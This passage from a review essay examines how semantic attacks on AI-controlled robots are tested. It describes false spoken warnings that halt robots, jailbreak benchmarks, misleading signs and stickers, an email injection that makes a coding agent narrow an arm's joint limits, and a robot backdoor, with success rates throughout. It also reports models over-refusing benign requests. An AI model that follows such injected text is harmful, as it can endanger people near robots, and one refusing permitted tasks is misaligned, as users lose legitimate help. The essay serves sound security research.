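In the fruit task, the model had to name one of three baskets, so it could not answer that it would stop. Many other tests count an attack as successful only if it causes a particular wrong action, so a robot that freezes counts as having resisted the attack. The failure count in *BadWAM* is an exception.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, studied attacks that aim to stop a household robot. The robot picks up a false warning through its microphone and halts or stalls. Its errands included fetching a baby's bottle and taking a walker to someone, tasks where a delay could matter a lot.

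Steinberg and Gal simulated the robot and played no sound. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a home, a text transcript presented as microphone input, the conversation so far and the current task. It then chose one of 25 actions. They counted complete stops and a wider category of disruption that included needless calls for human help and replies that acknowledged the warning without continuing the task. They limit their claims to the model's decisions.

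With the five most effective false warnings and no defence, the four models stopped in 45.0% to 84.0% of trials. Across all 15 warnings, the range was 9.6% to 40.4%. Without a false warning, they stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials.

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on which outcome is measured. When one defence told Qwen3-VL to treat all audio as unreliable, the model's complete stops fell from 84.0% to 10.0%, but its disruption rate rose slightly, from 96.0% to 98.0%. In most trials, the model now acknowledged the warning and stalled.

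Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points of this disruption to the attack, which implies that the defended model disrupted its own task in about two thirds of trials without an attack. Elsewhere, however, they give 59.8% as the highest such rate for this model.

The same defence also cut each of the four models' response rate to genuine hazards to below 7%. Masking has the same drawback in a milder form. A robot working alone could perhaps ignore every voice except its owner's, but a robot among people has to react when a stranger warns it that a child is behind it. Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend checks outside the language model, such as verifying the speaker's voice before the words reach the model, but they did not test any.

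Even here, the people were part of a generated picture. The fruit photographs were for a task that involves no people. In a real kitchen, a colleague may reach for the same mug, step into the arm's path, or pick up the note and throw it away. Each of these actions changes what the robot should do next, and a still image can't include any of them.

Steinberg and Gal moved towards longer tasks by testing four-turn conversations in which the model saw its own earlier replies. With no defence, Qwen3-VL stopped on 87.0% of the attacked turns, compared with 28.2% of single decisions. They conclude that conversation strengthens the attack, but this depends on which warnings are compared. With the five most effective warnings, Qwen3-VL already stopped in 84.0% of single decisions. GPT-5-Nano stopped in 70.4% of such decisions but on only 24.2% of the attacked turns in conversation. Four turns is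 still a short task, and it remains unclear whether longer exposure helps the attacker.

### Eighteen kinds of consequence

A more systematic way to choose tasks is to start from the harm a robot could do. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a test collection for jailbreaking attacks, begins with the safety standards for industrial robots (ISO 10218) and for robots that share a workspace with people (ISO/TS 15066). A language model extracted possible categories of harm from the standards. Human experts then removed categories that were too specific, merged overlapping ones, and added others from accident reports and earlier research. They also drew on Asimov's laws of robotics.

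The resulting list has 18 categories, and a fruit-sorting test covers almost none of them. Six concern movement and contact: collisions with people, collisions with other robots, collisions with objects, excessive force, unsafe motion, and trapping or crushing. The other twelve include unauthorised recording, discrimination, theft, trespassing and blocking a public route.

For each category, the researchers wrote five pairs of goals, one harmful and one benign, and had an image model generate a scene in which a robot could carry out either. For example, the harmful goal might be to use excessive force when handing over an object, and the benign goal to hand it over with a gentle grip. They also added pairs to 500 images from five existing collections of robot and driving data.

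The pairs prevent a model from getting a good score by refusing everything. The benchmark combines the security rate *SR*, the share of harmful goals that the model rejects, with the utility rate *UR*, the share of benign goals that it accepts, in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{SU-HM} = \frac{2 \cdot SR \cdot UR}{SR + UR}.$$

A model that refuses every request has an *SR* of 100% and a *UR* of 0%, so its combined score is zero.

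The broader list showed that models can be over-cautious and reject benign goals, and tests with only everyday tasks would have missed much of this. With no attack, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 98% to 100% of the benign goals in each of the five existing collections, but only 79.58% in the new one. Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptance rate fell to 81.08% in the new collection. The new scenes involve subjects such as hazardous materials and private information, where even a proper request may look suspicious.

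Yeke and colleagues then tried four attack methods on Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planning model for robots. The most effective method succeeded on 29% of the goals in one collection and 99% in another. The model, attack method and scoring were the same, so the choice of scenes and goals accounts for nearly all of the difference. Someone who tested only one collection could have judged the model fairly resistant or almost defenceless, depending on which one they used.

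On the new collection, the four methods succeeded in 94.44%, 81.11%, 7.78% and 6.67% of cases. The benchmark averages them, which gives an *SR* of 52.50%. That score summarises the four methods reasonably well but is a poor estimate of safety, because an attacker who knows which method works best will use it. RoboGuard, a defence that checks the robot's plan against safety rules, cut the second-best method from 81.11% to 31.11% but left the best at 94.44%. The scoring also slightly favours RoboGuard, since it counts an attack against RoboGuard only if the same attack also succeeded without the defence.

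The harmful goals are also easy to recognise. For the existing images, the researchers asked a model to write unmistakably malicious instructions. This suits a test of jailbreaking but provides little evidence about attacks like the note beside the mug, which contains no objectionable request. *RoboJailBench* therefore covers many consequences, but mainly tests attacks made through the instruction itself.

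### Does a broader list make a test more physical?

In each *RoboJailBench* trial, the model receives one image and one instruction and answers "okay" or "deny". Nothing moves in any category, whether the harm is hateful speech or a crushed hand. The most effective attack scored 100% on the 30 new scenes in the six categories of movement and contact, which means the model answered "okay" all 30 times. The score doesn't show how often a robot would hurt someone.

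That answer is weaker evidence than a plan, because the researchers asked the model to judge whether each request was malicious, not to work out how to carry it out. Approving excessive force doesn't show that the model could make a gripper squeeze harder, or that the gripper would allow it. Yeke and colleagues found a related problem with RoboGuard, which could drop words such as "boiling" when it translated requests into plans. The danger often depends on how the robot does something, and a plan made of simple steps like picking up and placing may be unable to express that.

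The variety of tasks and the stage at which a test measures success are therefore separate choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave their humanoid only one task, but their attack made it walk off its route. Yeke and colleagues propose linking their benchmark to a physics simulator, so that each action would change the next image. That would let them test attacks that unfold over time, though only in simulation.

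A longer list of harms makes physical testing more expensive, because each kind needs its own measurement. Excessive force requires a force sensor, and trespassing requires a building with a boundary that the robot can cross. But some harms on the list are easy to check on a real robot. To find out whether a robot keeps a recording it should have deleted, an experimenter can let it film an empty room and then look at its storage. No one has to stand near a moving arm, and the experimenter can check for the file itself instead of relying on model output that only describes saving it.

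## Do results carry over between robots and models?

Suppose a laboratory finds that a printed note diverts its kitchen arm in 60 of 100 errands. That rate may not hold for another robot, which may run a different model, have a different body, accept different commands and work in a darker kitchen. Liu and colleagues' survey recommends testing whether attacks transfer between models, scenes and robots, and from simulation to reality. The software interface between the model and the robot belongs on that list too. Each of these differences affects the attack success rate for a different reason, so readers who are told that an attack "transfers" also need to know what changed.

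### The robots in the tests and the robots on the market

Most of the real robots in these tests are small. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) attacked an SO-100, a small six-jointed arm. The Kinova arm in the printed-note study never moved. Robey and colleagues used the Go2 robot dog and, according to Gong and colleagues, the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled ground vehicle. Burbano and colleagues used a small car. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a small camera vehicle that took its commands from a server. The humanoid that Liu, Wang and colleagues sent off its route is an exception. Other robots appear only in simulation, such as the TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled research robot, in Dorzhiev's *RIPA*.

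Small research robots are affordable, easy to reprogram and unlikely to injure anyone when an attack works. But they differ from many of the robots that people now buy or work beside. None of the tests above included Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot, or NEO, 1X's humanoid for the home.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot models became available as cloud services in October 2026. The Pi API trains a model on a customer's own robot data and then hosts it. The Dream API controls two-armed robots that are new to its model, and PokeBot's RoboAPI does the same for single arms. General-purpose models can also drive an arm without special training, as researchers found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after its release in September 2026. When one hosted model runs many kinds of robot, a weakness in it could affect robots that no security researcher has tested.

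### Another model

Models that are better at reading text in images may be easier to mislead with signs, because a sign's words can only affect a model that can read them. Ling and colleagues tested ten vision-language models from 2024 with misleading signs in a city simulator and an indoor one. The models answered questions, planned tasks or chose where to go. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained the attacker's target word. Most success rates were above 70%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's were only 16% to 35%, and they suggest that it was worse at reading text in images.

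Reading ability can't be the whole explanation. In the simulated city, GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's word in 92% of planning trials and 95% of navigation trials, so it could evidently read the signs. But it gave that word in only 20% of question-answering trials.

Ling and colleagues chose their signs without querying the models under attack, so the high success rates are good evidence that this kind of sign works on models from several companies, at least by a lenient scoring rule. That rule would count an attack as successful even if the model repeated the target word while rejecting the sign.

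Other comparisons also show large differences between models. Attacks succeeded less often against Qwen3-VL in the printed-note study, and against InternVL in CHAI, than against GPT-4o. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of misleading text in household robot tasks, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten words reduced accuracy by 2.67 to 66.37 percentage points. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for use in smart glasses and found that several relied on text in the scene so heavily that they ignored the rest of the picture.

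Models also differ when they don't have to read an image. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev gave five language models the false instruction as text. He varied the model and the wording of the false instruction, kept the simulated robot, standing instructions and model settings the same, and ran each combination 100 times. The robot was supposed to drive to zone A, and the attack succeeded if it drove to zone B.

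| Model | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 83.5% average does not describe any model in the table well. Two models never followed the first wording and always followed the other two wordings, so a tester who tried only the first would have called them safe.

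Model size didn't predict the results either. Gemma, the smallest model, had the same results as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Dorzhiev suspects that some models have learned in training to resist familiar attack phrases, but he didn't test this. He also cautions that the models differ in family, training and hosting company as well as size.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested nine VLA models in simulation, using slightly altered instructions that still appeared to ask for the user's task. They fixed the scene and starting position in each episode. They counted an attack as successful only if the final state met the attacker's goal and failed the user's, so the attack success rate is an execution-level rate. It ranged from 82.8% for VLA-0 to 97.5% for π0.5 and was above 90% for seven of the nine models.

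The researchers searched for a new instruction for each of the nine models, so their result doesn't mean that one instruction fooled them all. They could also query each model as often as the search required, which they acknowledge may overestimate what an attacker could do to a locked-down robot. The result shows that the models share a weakness, but an attacker who has practised on one may still fail on another.

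A stricter test is to develop an attack on one model and apply it unchanged to others. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) did this with adversarial patches, which aren't semantic attacks but raise the same question. The strongest earlier patch method caused failures in an average of only 37.53% of trials on models it hadn't been tuned for.

The ranking of the nine VLA models also depends on which episodes are counted. Puthumanaillam and colleagues counted only episodes in which the model could complete both the user's task and the attacker's when asked directly. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task in 69.4% of episodes, so its 91.8% attack success rate amounts to at most about 64% of all episodes. VLA-0 was more capable, and its 82.8% rate amounts to at least about 72% of all episodes. VLA-0 has the lowest published rate of the nine, but the attack would probably succeed on it more often than on OpenVLA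 if all episodes were counted.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorzhiev | Five language models, three wordings | Simulated robot, standing instructions, choice of two zones | 0% to 100% |
| Ling and colleagues, simulation | Ten vision-language models, three tasks, two simulators | Method of choosing signs, scoring rule | 16% to 98% |
| Ling and colleagues, vehicle | Six of the ten models | Vehicle, navigation task, list of actions | 80% to 98% |
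| Puthumanaillam and colleagues, simulation | Nine VLA models, with a new search for each | Scenes, starting positions, rule for success | 82.8% to 97.5% |

### Another robot body

The same wrong command can have very different consequences depending on the robot's body. An order to turn back sends a wheeled robot on a detour, but it may make a two-legged robot fall if it is halfway up a staircase. The body also affects what the robot can see. An arm with an overhead camera can easily see a note on a kitchen counter, but a robot dog would probably be too low to see it.

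Any robot with the necessary skills can follow a planner's instruction to take the mug to the sink. A VLA model outputs movements, so it often needs further training before it can control a different body. Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained several models on a small set of recordings from the SO-100 arm, then repeated their attack on the physical robot. The robot had performed its original tasks reliably, but its success rate collapsed under attack.

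That is good evidence that the weakness can persist in a different robot body. It doesn't isolate the effect of the body, because the model's weights and the scenes changed too. Robey and colleagues' results have a similar limitation, since their three systems differed in the attacker's level of access as well as in the robot.

*Silent Sabotage* (2026) used a better design for this purpose, though it studied a backdoor rather than a semantic attack. It tested different robots, including Unitree's Go1 robot dog, with different language models and maps, and ran ten trials of each combination. The attack succeeded in every trial except one, in which the robot happened to start near a door and left the room before the attack could begin. Because the attack almost always succeeded, the experiment couldn't show whether one robot is more vulnerable than another. The same combinations of robots,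 models and maps would be useful for testing printed notes, preferably with an attack that sometimes fails.

### Another software interface

A hijacked model can use only the actions that its software offers. The vehicle that Ling and colleagues used had six possible outputs: stop, turn left, turn right, move forward, step back and task completed. A sign could therefore make it go the wrong way but couldn't make it open a drawer.

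An attacker has more options when the system controlling a robot can also use other software. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave control of a simulated arm to a coding agent, a program that writes and runs its own code. The agent could also read email and edit files. In one example, a false claim in an email leads the agent to reduce a joint's permitted rotation from 320 to 40 degrees. This attack works even if the arm never moves, and the new limit stays in place for later tasks.

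Sun and Zhang tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Attacks through emails, software updates and messages from the robot's own software succeeded in 82% to 91% of tasks, or 9 to 10 out of 11, so the highest and lowest rates differ by one task. The rates also mix two kinds of success, because an attack on the robot's settings counted as a success as soon as the settings file changed.

Interfaces also differ in how an attacker's text reaches the model. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) added the text directly to the planner's list of observations, without using a camera or text-recognition software. The study therefore treats its success rates as an upper bound, since a robot reading signs through a real camera would sometimes misread them.

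A poor input channel doesn't always protect a robot much, however. In Dorzhiev's test with synthetic speech, the transcription software garbled one instruction, with a word error rate of 91.7%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still sent the robot to the wrong zone in 29 of 30 runs. Dorzhiev also fed false LiDAR readings into the robot's software, which turned them into a written description of obstacles, and DeepSeek responded as the attacker wanted in all 90 runs. He used only DeepSeek for the speech and LiDAR tests, so they don't show whether the other four models would have reacted the same way.

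In one experiment, Puthumanaillam and colleagues left the model π0.5 unchanged but put a program in front of it that replaced each instruction with the closest match from a list of approved tasks. The attack success rate fell from 95.1% to 7.4%, while the model kept 94.2% of its clean success. A result for π0.5 without the list is therefore weak evidence about a product that has one. However, a robot that accepts only approved tasks can't handle the open-ended requests that language models were meant to make possible.

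Models can behave differently even behind the same interface. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes ROSClaw, a system that checks each proposed action against set limits before the robot acts. In tests, some models proposed actions outside those limits up to 4.8 times as often as others. That difference could matter a good deal if the checks are incomplete.

### Another site

Moving a robot to another room changes the lighting, and the distance and angle from which it sees a sign. Ling and colleagues tested their vehicle in an office, elsewhere indoors and on an outdoor road. They also varied the viewing conditions separately. Depending on the model, the attack success rate was 81% to 99% at one metre and 5% to 36% at five metres. Darkness mattered less than distance, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night.

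Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint, but their figures don't support this at steep angles. The attack's success rates were 67% to 99% when the camera faced the sign and 3% to 31% at an angle of 60 degrees. A robot in a kitchen could see a note at such an angle if it were on the wall beside the robot instead of the wall opposite.

The effect of a new site can also depend on the model. For GPT-4 Turbo, the attack success rate was 98% with English text but 19% to 24% with Chinese, French or Spanish text. For GPT-4o, the same language changes lowered it only from 95% to 87% or 88%. A tester therefore can't assume that the reduction measured on one model applies to another.

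Zhu and colleagues found that some models became overly cautious around real people, although they had operated smoothly in similar simulated scenes. A result from an empty laboratory may therefore not hold in a busy kitchen, even with the same robot and note.

### Old models and models that disappear

Studies published in 2026 often tested models that were no longer new. All ten models in the study by Ling and colleagues date from 2024, and the printed-note study still included GPT-4o. *EnvTrap* (November 2026), a study of dangerous object layouts, used OpenVLA and π0 for its physical trials.

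There are sensible reasons to test attacks on older models such as OpenVLA. Its weights are public and don't change, so another laboratory can repeat a test on exactly the same model. Using older models also makes it easier to compare a new attack with earlier ones, and some robots in use will keep an old model for years.

But the models' ability to control robots has improved quickly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compared general-purpose models with 40 specialised robot models on the same set of simulated tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of episodes, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% and ranked above all 40 specialised models. An attacker who hijacked GPT-5.5 would have controlled a robot that could hardly do anything. Even if a newer model is no easier to mislead, the same attack may cause more harm because the model is better at controlling the robot.

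Tests on current models have begun to appear. Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a collection of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, and used it to test six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that, in the simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra caused actual or potential harm in 11.23% of runs and GPT-6 Luna in 61.23%. These two models come from the same company and generation, yet their harm rates differ more than fivefold, so a result for one 2026 model can't be assumed to hold for the others.

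Only 12 of the 92 simulated tasks involve injected instructions, so the overall harm rates do not measure semantic attacks. Astra's 11.23% harm rate corresponds to 31 harmful runs out of 276, with three runs per task. The injection tasks account for 36 of the 276 runs, so the attacker's success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the harmful runs were injection runs, to 86%, if all 31 were.

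Physical evidence for the newest models is even scarcer. RoboRisk has two physical injection tasks. Sun and Zhang ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm, and none involved injection. Outsiders also can't test some of the most relevant models, such as Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google offers only to its partners.

Hosted models are also hard to retest, because the company that runs them can change or withdraw them. Three of the ten models in the study by Ling and colleagues had names ending in "latest", a label that a company can move to a newer version. Anthropic withdrew one of the three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2025, so another laboratory can reuse the signs and the vehicle but can't repeat the original test of that model.

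Knowing the exact model version isn't enough to reproduce a result either. In Sun and Zhang's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out half of the harmful user requests when set to reason briefly and all of them when set to reason at length. The server running the model can also affect the measured rate. Dorzhiev used settings that should have made the models' answers repeatable, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still varied from run to run. In 15 of the 100 runs behind its 61% attack success rate, the server took more than eight seconds to reply, and Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks. Without them, the rate would be about 72%.

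Because a company may withdraw a model after it has been tested, testers can record the version, date and settings, keep every input and output, and run the same trials on an open-weight model. If a second laboratory later reproduces the result on the open-weight model but gets a different one on the current hosted model, the difference is more likely to come from the hosted model than from the new laboratory's robot or room.

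## What can simulation show, and where does it mislead?

A simulator is a program that computes what a robot's cameras would see and how objects would move when the robot acts. It avoids much of the trouble of comparing results from different robots and rooms, because a second laboratory can download exactly the same kitchen. A tester can put a mug in the same spot a thousand times, and can replace a malicious note with a harmless one without changing anything else. Simulated tests also don't require anyone to stand near a moving robot arm.

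Scoring is also easier in simulation. On a real counter, someone has to decide whether a mug leaning against the tap is "in" the sink, but a simulator stores the position of every object, so the rule can be exact. *EnvTrap*, the study of dangerous object layouts, used the physics simulator MuJoCo to register falls, spills and collisions. Its researchers also ran each layout for 30 seconds without the robot to check that nothing would topple by itself, which would be tedious to do with real objects for 143 kinds of layout.

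A simulator can also run the whole control loop, so it can show what a robot does after misreading something, whereas a still-image test records only the wrong label. In *Not What You Asked For*, the study of misleading text in household tasks, the simulated robot sometimes misread a sticker early in a run, explored the home for several more seconds and then came back to collect the sticker. It relied on an entry in its stored map and did not look again.

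### How much of the evidence is simulated?

According to Liu and colleagues, a large fraction of the 58 attack studies in their survey still rely mainly on simulation. Their table lists where each study tested its attack, but the number of simulation-based studies depends on the counting rule. The right-hand column below covers only the 23 studies whose attack involves the user's instruction, or text and other meaningful objects in the scene.

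| Rule for "simulation only" | All 58 studies | Instruction or scene text (23) |
|---|---|---|
| The label is exactly "Simulation" | 19 (33%) | 9 (39%) |
| Also count simulations of several robots or agents | 22 (38%) | 10 (43%) |
| Also count "Simulation / 3D environment" and "Simulation / embodied scenarios" | 24 (41%) | 12 (52%) |

The labels are too coarse for the exact figures to mean much. Six of the 23 include the words "real robot", but no robot moved in two of those studies: the printed-note study by Samarakoon and colleagues, and Steinberg and Gal's simulation of a household robot. Dorzhiev's *RIPA* is labelled a "ROS2 experimental system", so it falls outside all three rows, although its robot was simulated too.

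The label for *Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026) has the opposite error, because it mentions only the virtual tests. The study tested objects carrying text in a virtual office, home and suburban neighbourhood, and then in three real places of the same kinds. Correcting these entries brings the widest count to 13 of the 23 studies and leaves four whose label mentions a real robot. Other labels may contain similar mistakes.

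The label "simulation + real robot" can be correct without showing how many trials were real. It could describe a thousand simulated trials and five real ones. Testing in a real place also doesn't necessarily mean that a robot acted, since Li and Chen counted the models' answers about camera images there too.

### What simulators leave out

Simulators often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and safety stops, as Liu and colleagues point out. Simulated attack rates are therefore probably too high when the robot has to finish a task for the attacker, such as putting the mug in the sink, though not in every case. Suppose a real robot has an 80% chance each of reading the note, reaching the mug and grasping it. If those chances are independent, all three steps will work in only about half of the attempts, whereas in an idealised simulator they may always work.

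But if an attacker wants an accident or a halt, the same idealisation can make the simulated rate too low. The directions in this table come from reasoning rather than measurement, and each has exceptions.

| What the simulator idealises | Simulated rate if the attacker wants the mug in the sink | Simulated rate if the attacker wants an accident or a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Text is sharp and flat | Too high | Too high, if the robot has to read it |
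| Lighting is even | Too high | Unclear, since poor light also causes accidents |
| Objects attach to the gripper without contact forces | Too high | Too low for accidents, since nothing slips |
| The world waits while the model computes | Usually too high | Often too low for accidents, since a real robot reacts late |
| Skills always work | Too high | Too low for accidents |
| There are no safety stops | Too high | Too high for collisions, too low for halts |

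A simulated note is typically a clean image on a flat surface. A real one may be creased or reflect a window, and the robot may be moving when it takes the picture. Liu and colleagues add that a physical attack must also work despite automatic camera exposure. However, a simulator that produces small images can make text illegible that a real camera would capture, which would lower the attack's success rate in simulation. The printed signs that Burbano and colleagues photographed misled GPT-4o at least as easily as most of the signs they added by software. The tasks differed, so this doesn't settle whether real print strengthens or weakens an attack, but it is a reason not to assume that it always weakens one.

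Poor light makes the note harder to read and the mug harder to find, so it can lower both the attack success rate and the clean success rate. A tester who measures only the attack success rate may mistake the effect of poor light for that of a defence.

**Contact and skills.** Some simulators treat an object as grasped once the gripper is close enough. This makes it easier for an attacker to get an object moved, but it also prevents a cup from slipping, so the test can't detect a resulting spill. Ready-made skills can also greatly affect results, as *Auriga* showed when the model had to use a simulated arm instead of moving objects directly.

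Many simulators pause until the model has answered, so they don't show the effects of delay. In a real kitchen, a mobile arm may roll past the note while it waits for a reply from a remote server, or a person may step into its path. Pausing also makes slow defences look better than they are. The safety model in *EnvTrap* took 158 to 171 milliseconds per check, which may be acceptable, but a ten-second check would score just as well if the simulator paused for it.

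A simulated arm without force limits can push through a kettle that would have stopped a real arm, which can make an attack look more successful than it would be in practice. An attack meant to halt the robot can look less successful, because a real protective stop may last until someone resets the robot, whereas a simulated robot without one may carry on at the next step.

Simulations also mostly leave out people. Zhu and colleagues saw extra caution around real people, and that caution would make simulated success rates too high for most attacks and too low for those that aim to make the robot freeze.

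### A household robot that rarely finishes its errand

*Not What You Asked For* combines several of these idealisations. It uses HomeRobot, a benchmark in the Habitat simulator in which a robot has to find a named household object, pick it up and place it on a given piece of furniture. The attack was a sticker with misleading text, and it counted as successful if the robot picked up anything other than the requested object.

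The robot was poor at this job even without a sticker.

| First failure without an attack | Episodes | Share of 1,199 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 860 | 71.7% |
| Picking it up | 159 | 13.3% |
| Reaching the furniture | 121 | 10.1% |
| Putting the object down | 49 | 4.1% |
| None | 10 | 0.8% |

The researchers tested the attack only on the 59 episodes that the robot had fully or partly completed. Under attack, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 7 of the 10 episodes it had fully completed and 33 of the 49 it had partly completed, or 40 of 59 overall (67.8%).

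The test left out the other 1,140 episodes, so the 67.8% attack success rate applies only to the 4.9% of episodes in which this robot could otherwise do most of the job. Over all 1,199 episodes, the rate could be anywhere from 3.3%, if the attack failed in every untested episode, to 98.4%, if it worked in all of them.

Most people are more interested in how the attack would affect a better robot than in the average for one that almost always fails. The reported rate is exact for the 59 episodes in which this robot succeeded, as the researchers say, but applying it to a better robot means generalising to other episodes. This robot may have succeeded in the 59 because the path was short or the object was in plain view, and a sticker would also be easier to see in such scenes. The researchers attribute the 19 failed attacks to viewing angle, obstruction and how much of the sticker appeared in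 the robot's cropped images. A better robot would also complete errands in cluttered rooms, where stickers are more often hidden, so its rate could be lower. It could also be higher if the robot were better at reading.

The objects that the robot picked up matter more than the overall success rate. In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, it picked up the sticker itself. Habitat made this easy because its grasp test checks distance and does not model contact. A real gripper would have trouble lifting a sticker off a table, so many of these 37 attacks would probably have ended with the gripper scraping the table. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and the robot picked up the knife. A real gripper can carry a knife, although there were only three such cases.

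The attack success rate also doesn't measure how often the robot delivered the wrong item. The robot put the wrong item down on the furniture in seven of the 59 episodes (11.9%). In the other 33 successful attacks, it carried the item there but failed to put it down, as it had without the sticker.

HomeRobot's object detector is not vulnerable to this kind of misleading text, so the researchers added CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, and let it overrule the detector. They argue that other robots rely on such models, and they first confirmed the weakness in EmbCLIP, a navigation system built on CLIP. Adding CLIP is a reasonable way to study how a misread label affects what the robot does afterwards, but it provides no evidence about how many household robots have the weakness.

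The paper attributes the failures without an attack to "the unmodified agent", which suggests that those runs didn't include CLIP. If so, the attacked runs differed from them in having both CLIP and the sticker. The paper describes no run with CLIP and a blank sticker, a control that would have separated their effects. The main finding would probably still hold under that control, since the robot has no obvious reason to fetch a blank sticker.

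### The same traps in simulation and on real arms

*EnvTrap* tested the same models on the same kinds of danger in simulation and on real robots, which allows a more direct comparison. The attacker only moves objects already in the scene. For example, someone tells the robot to clear a desk, and the object it is about to remove is holding up something heavy. Because the attacker uses no text, this isn't a study of semantic attacks.

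Each dangerous layout has two counterparts, an ordinary safe layout and a harmless rearrangement that serves as the matched control. In the harmless rearrangement, the objects have moved about as far as in the dangerous layout, but the heavy one stands beside its former support. In simulation, the seven models tested caused a hazardous outcome in 78.6% to 92.9% of dangerous layouts but in at most 1.4% of harmless rearrangements, so the arrangement was almost certainly the cause.

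The researchers first tested two of the models, OpenVLA and π0, on physical robots, with 60 trials per model in each condition, covering three of the seven kinds of trap. Both models often set off the traps but almost never caused harm in the harmless rearrangements. A larger test added RDT and the other four kinds of trap, with 140 trials per model in each condition.

| Model | Trap set off, simulated | Trap set off, real | Safe task completed, simulated | Safe task completed, real |
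|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 79.3% | 81.4% | 57.1% |
| π0 | 92.9% | 80.7% | 95.7% | 64.3% |
| RDT | 78.6% | 87.1% | 88.6% | 55.7% |
| Average | 83.8% | 82.4% | 88.6% | 59.0% |

On average, the simulator's accident rate was nearly right, but it overestimated the robots' success at ordinary tasks by almost 30 percentage points. The robots' clumsiness in reality hardly reduced accidents, because an arm doesn't need much skill to knock something over. An attacker who wanted the mug placed in the sink would probably have seen a much larger drop in success than the drop in accidents.

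The 83.8% and 82.4% figures also match closely because errors cancel out. The simulator looks much less accurate when the results of the three models are averaged separately for each kind of trap.

| Kind of trap | Simulated | Real | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object supports something else | 88.3% | 83.3% | −5.0 |
| A door or other moving part hits an object | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.0 |
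| Fast movement shakes the object loose | 88.3% | 75.0% | −13.3 |
| The grip is too shallow | 91.7% | 63.3% | −28.3 |
| A heat-sensitive object goes into a hot pan | 83.3% | 91.7% | +8.3 |
| An unsafe material goes into a microwave | 75.0% | 93.3% | +18.3 |
| Something blocks the direct path | 83.3% | 93.3% | +10.0 |

The simulator overestimated accidents most when they depended on the grip. Habitat had the opposite problem, because a grasp couldn't slip at all. A simulator that models contact can therefore still exaggerate the danger.

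These differences reflect more than the sim-to-real gap. The physical test used only one task for each kind of trap, and the researchers chose tasks they could set up repeatedly and reset safely. Each model had 20 trials per kind of trap, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

The simulator was least reliable at predicting how well the defence would work. The researchers trained a separate model to predict dangerous consequences and block the actions that would cause them. In simulation, this cut the average trap rate for these three models to 6.4%, but on the real robots 19.5% of the traps still went off. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected only about a third of the accidents that still happened with the defence. When an object blocked the direct path, the real rate with the defence was still 35% to 50%, depending on the model.

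### How researchers check a simulator

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), usually known as SIMPLER, is an influential early check of whether simulated scores match real ones for robots controlled by large models. The researchers adjusted the simulated arm to follow recorded movements of the real one and matched the scene's appearance to photographs. They then ran several robot models in both settings and compared the scores.

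One measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation, *r*, which is 1 if the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line. Another is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly the simulator misorders the models. For *K* models with simulated scores *S* and real scores *R*,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_j\; |R_i-R_j|\;\mathbb{I}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

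For each model, the formula looks at the pairs that include it and that the simulator puts in the wrong order, and takes the largest real difference among them. It then averages these differences over all models. A value of 0 means that the simulator puts every pair in the right order. Here is an invented example with four models.

| Model | Ordinary success, simulated | Ordinary success, real | Attack success, simulated | Attack success, real |
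|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

For ordinary tasks, the correlation (*r*) between simulated and real success rates is 0.99, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures ranking errors, is 0. The simulator is good for choosing between the models, although it overstates their success by 20 percentage points on average. Correlation ignores a constant error of this kind, so even a very high *r* doesn't justify treating a simulated success rate as a real one.

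Under attack, *r* falls to 0.43. The simulator ranks A above B and C, but in reality B is 20 points higher than A, and C is 10 points higher than A. The largest ranking errors are therefore 20 points for A, 20 for B, 10 for C and 0 for D, which average to an MMRV of 12.5 points.

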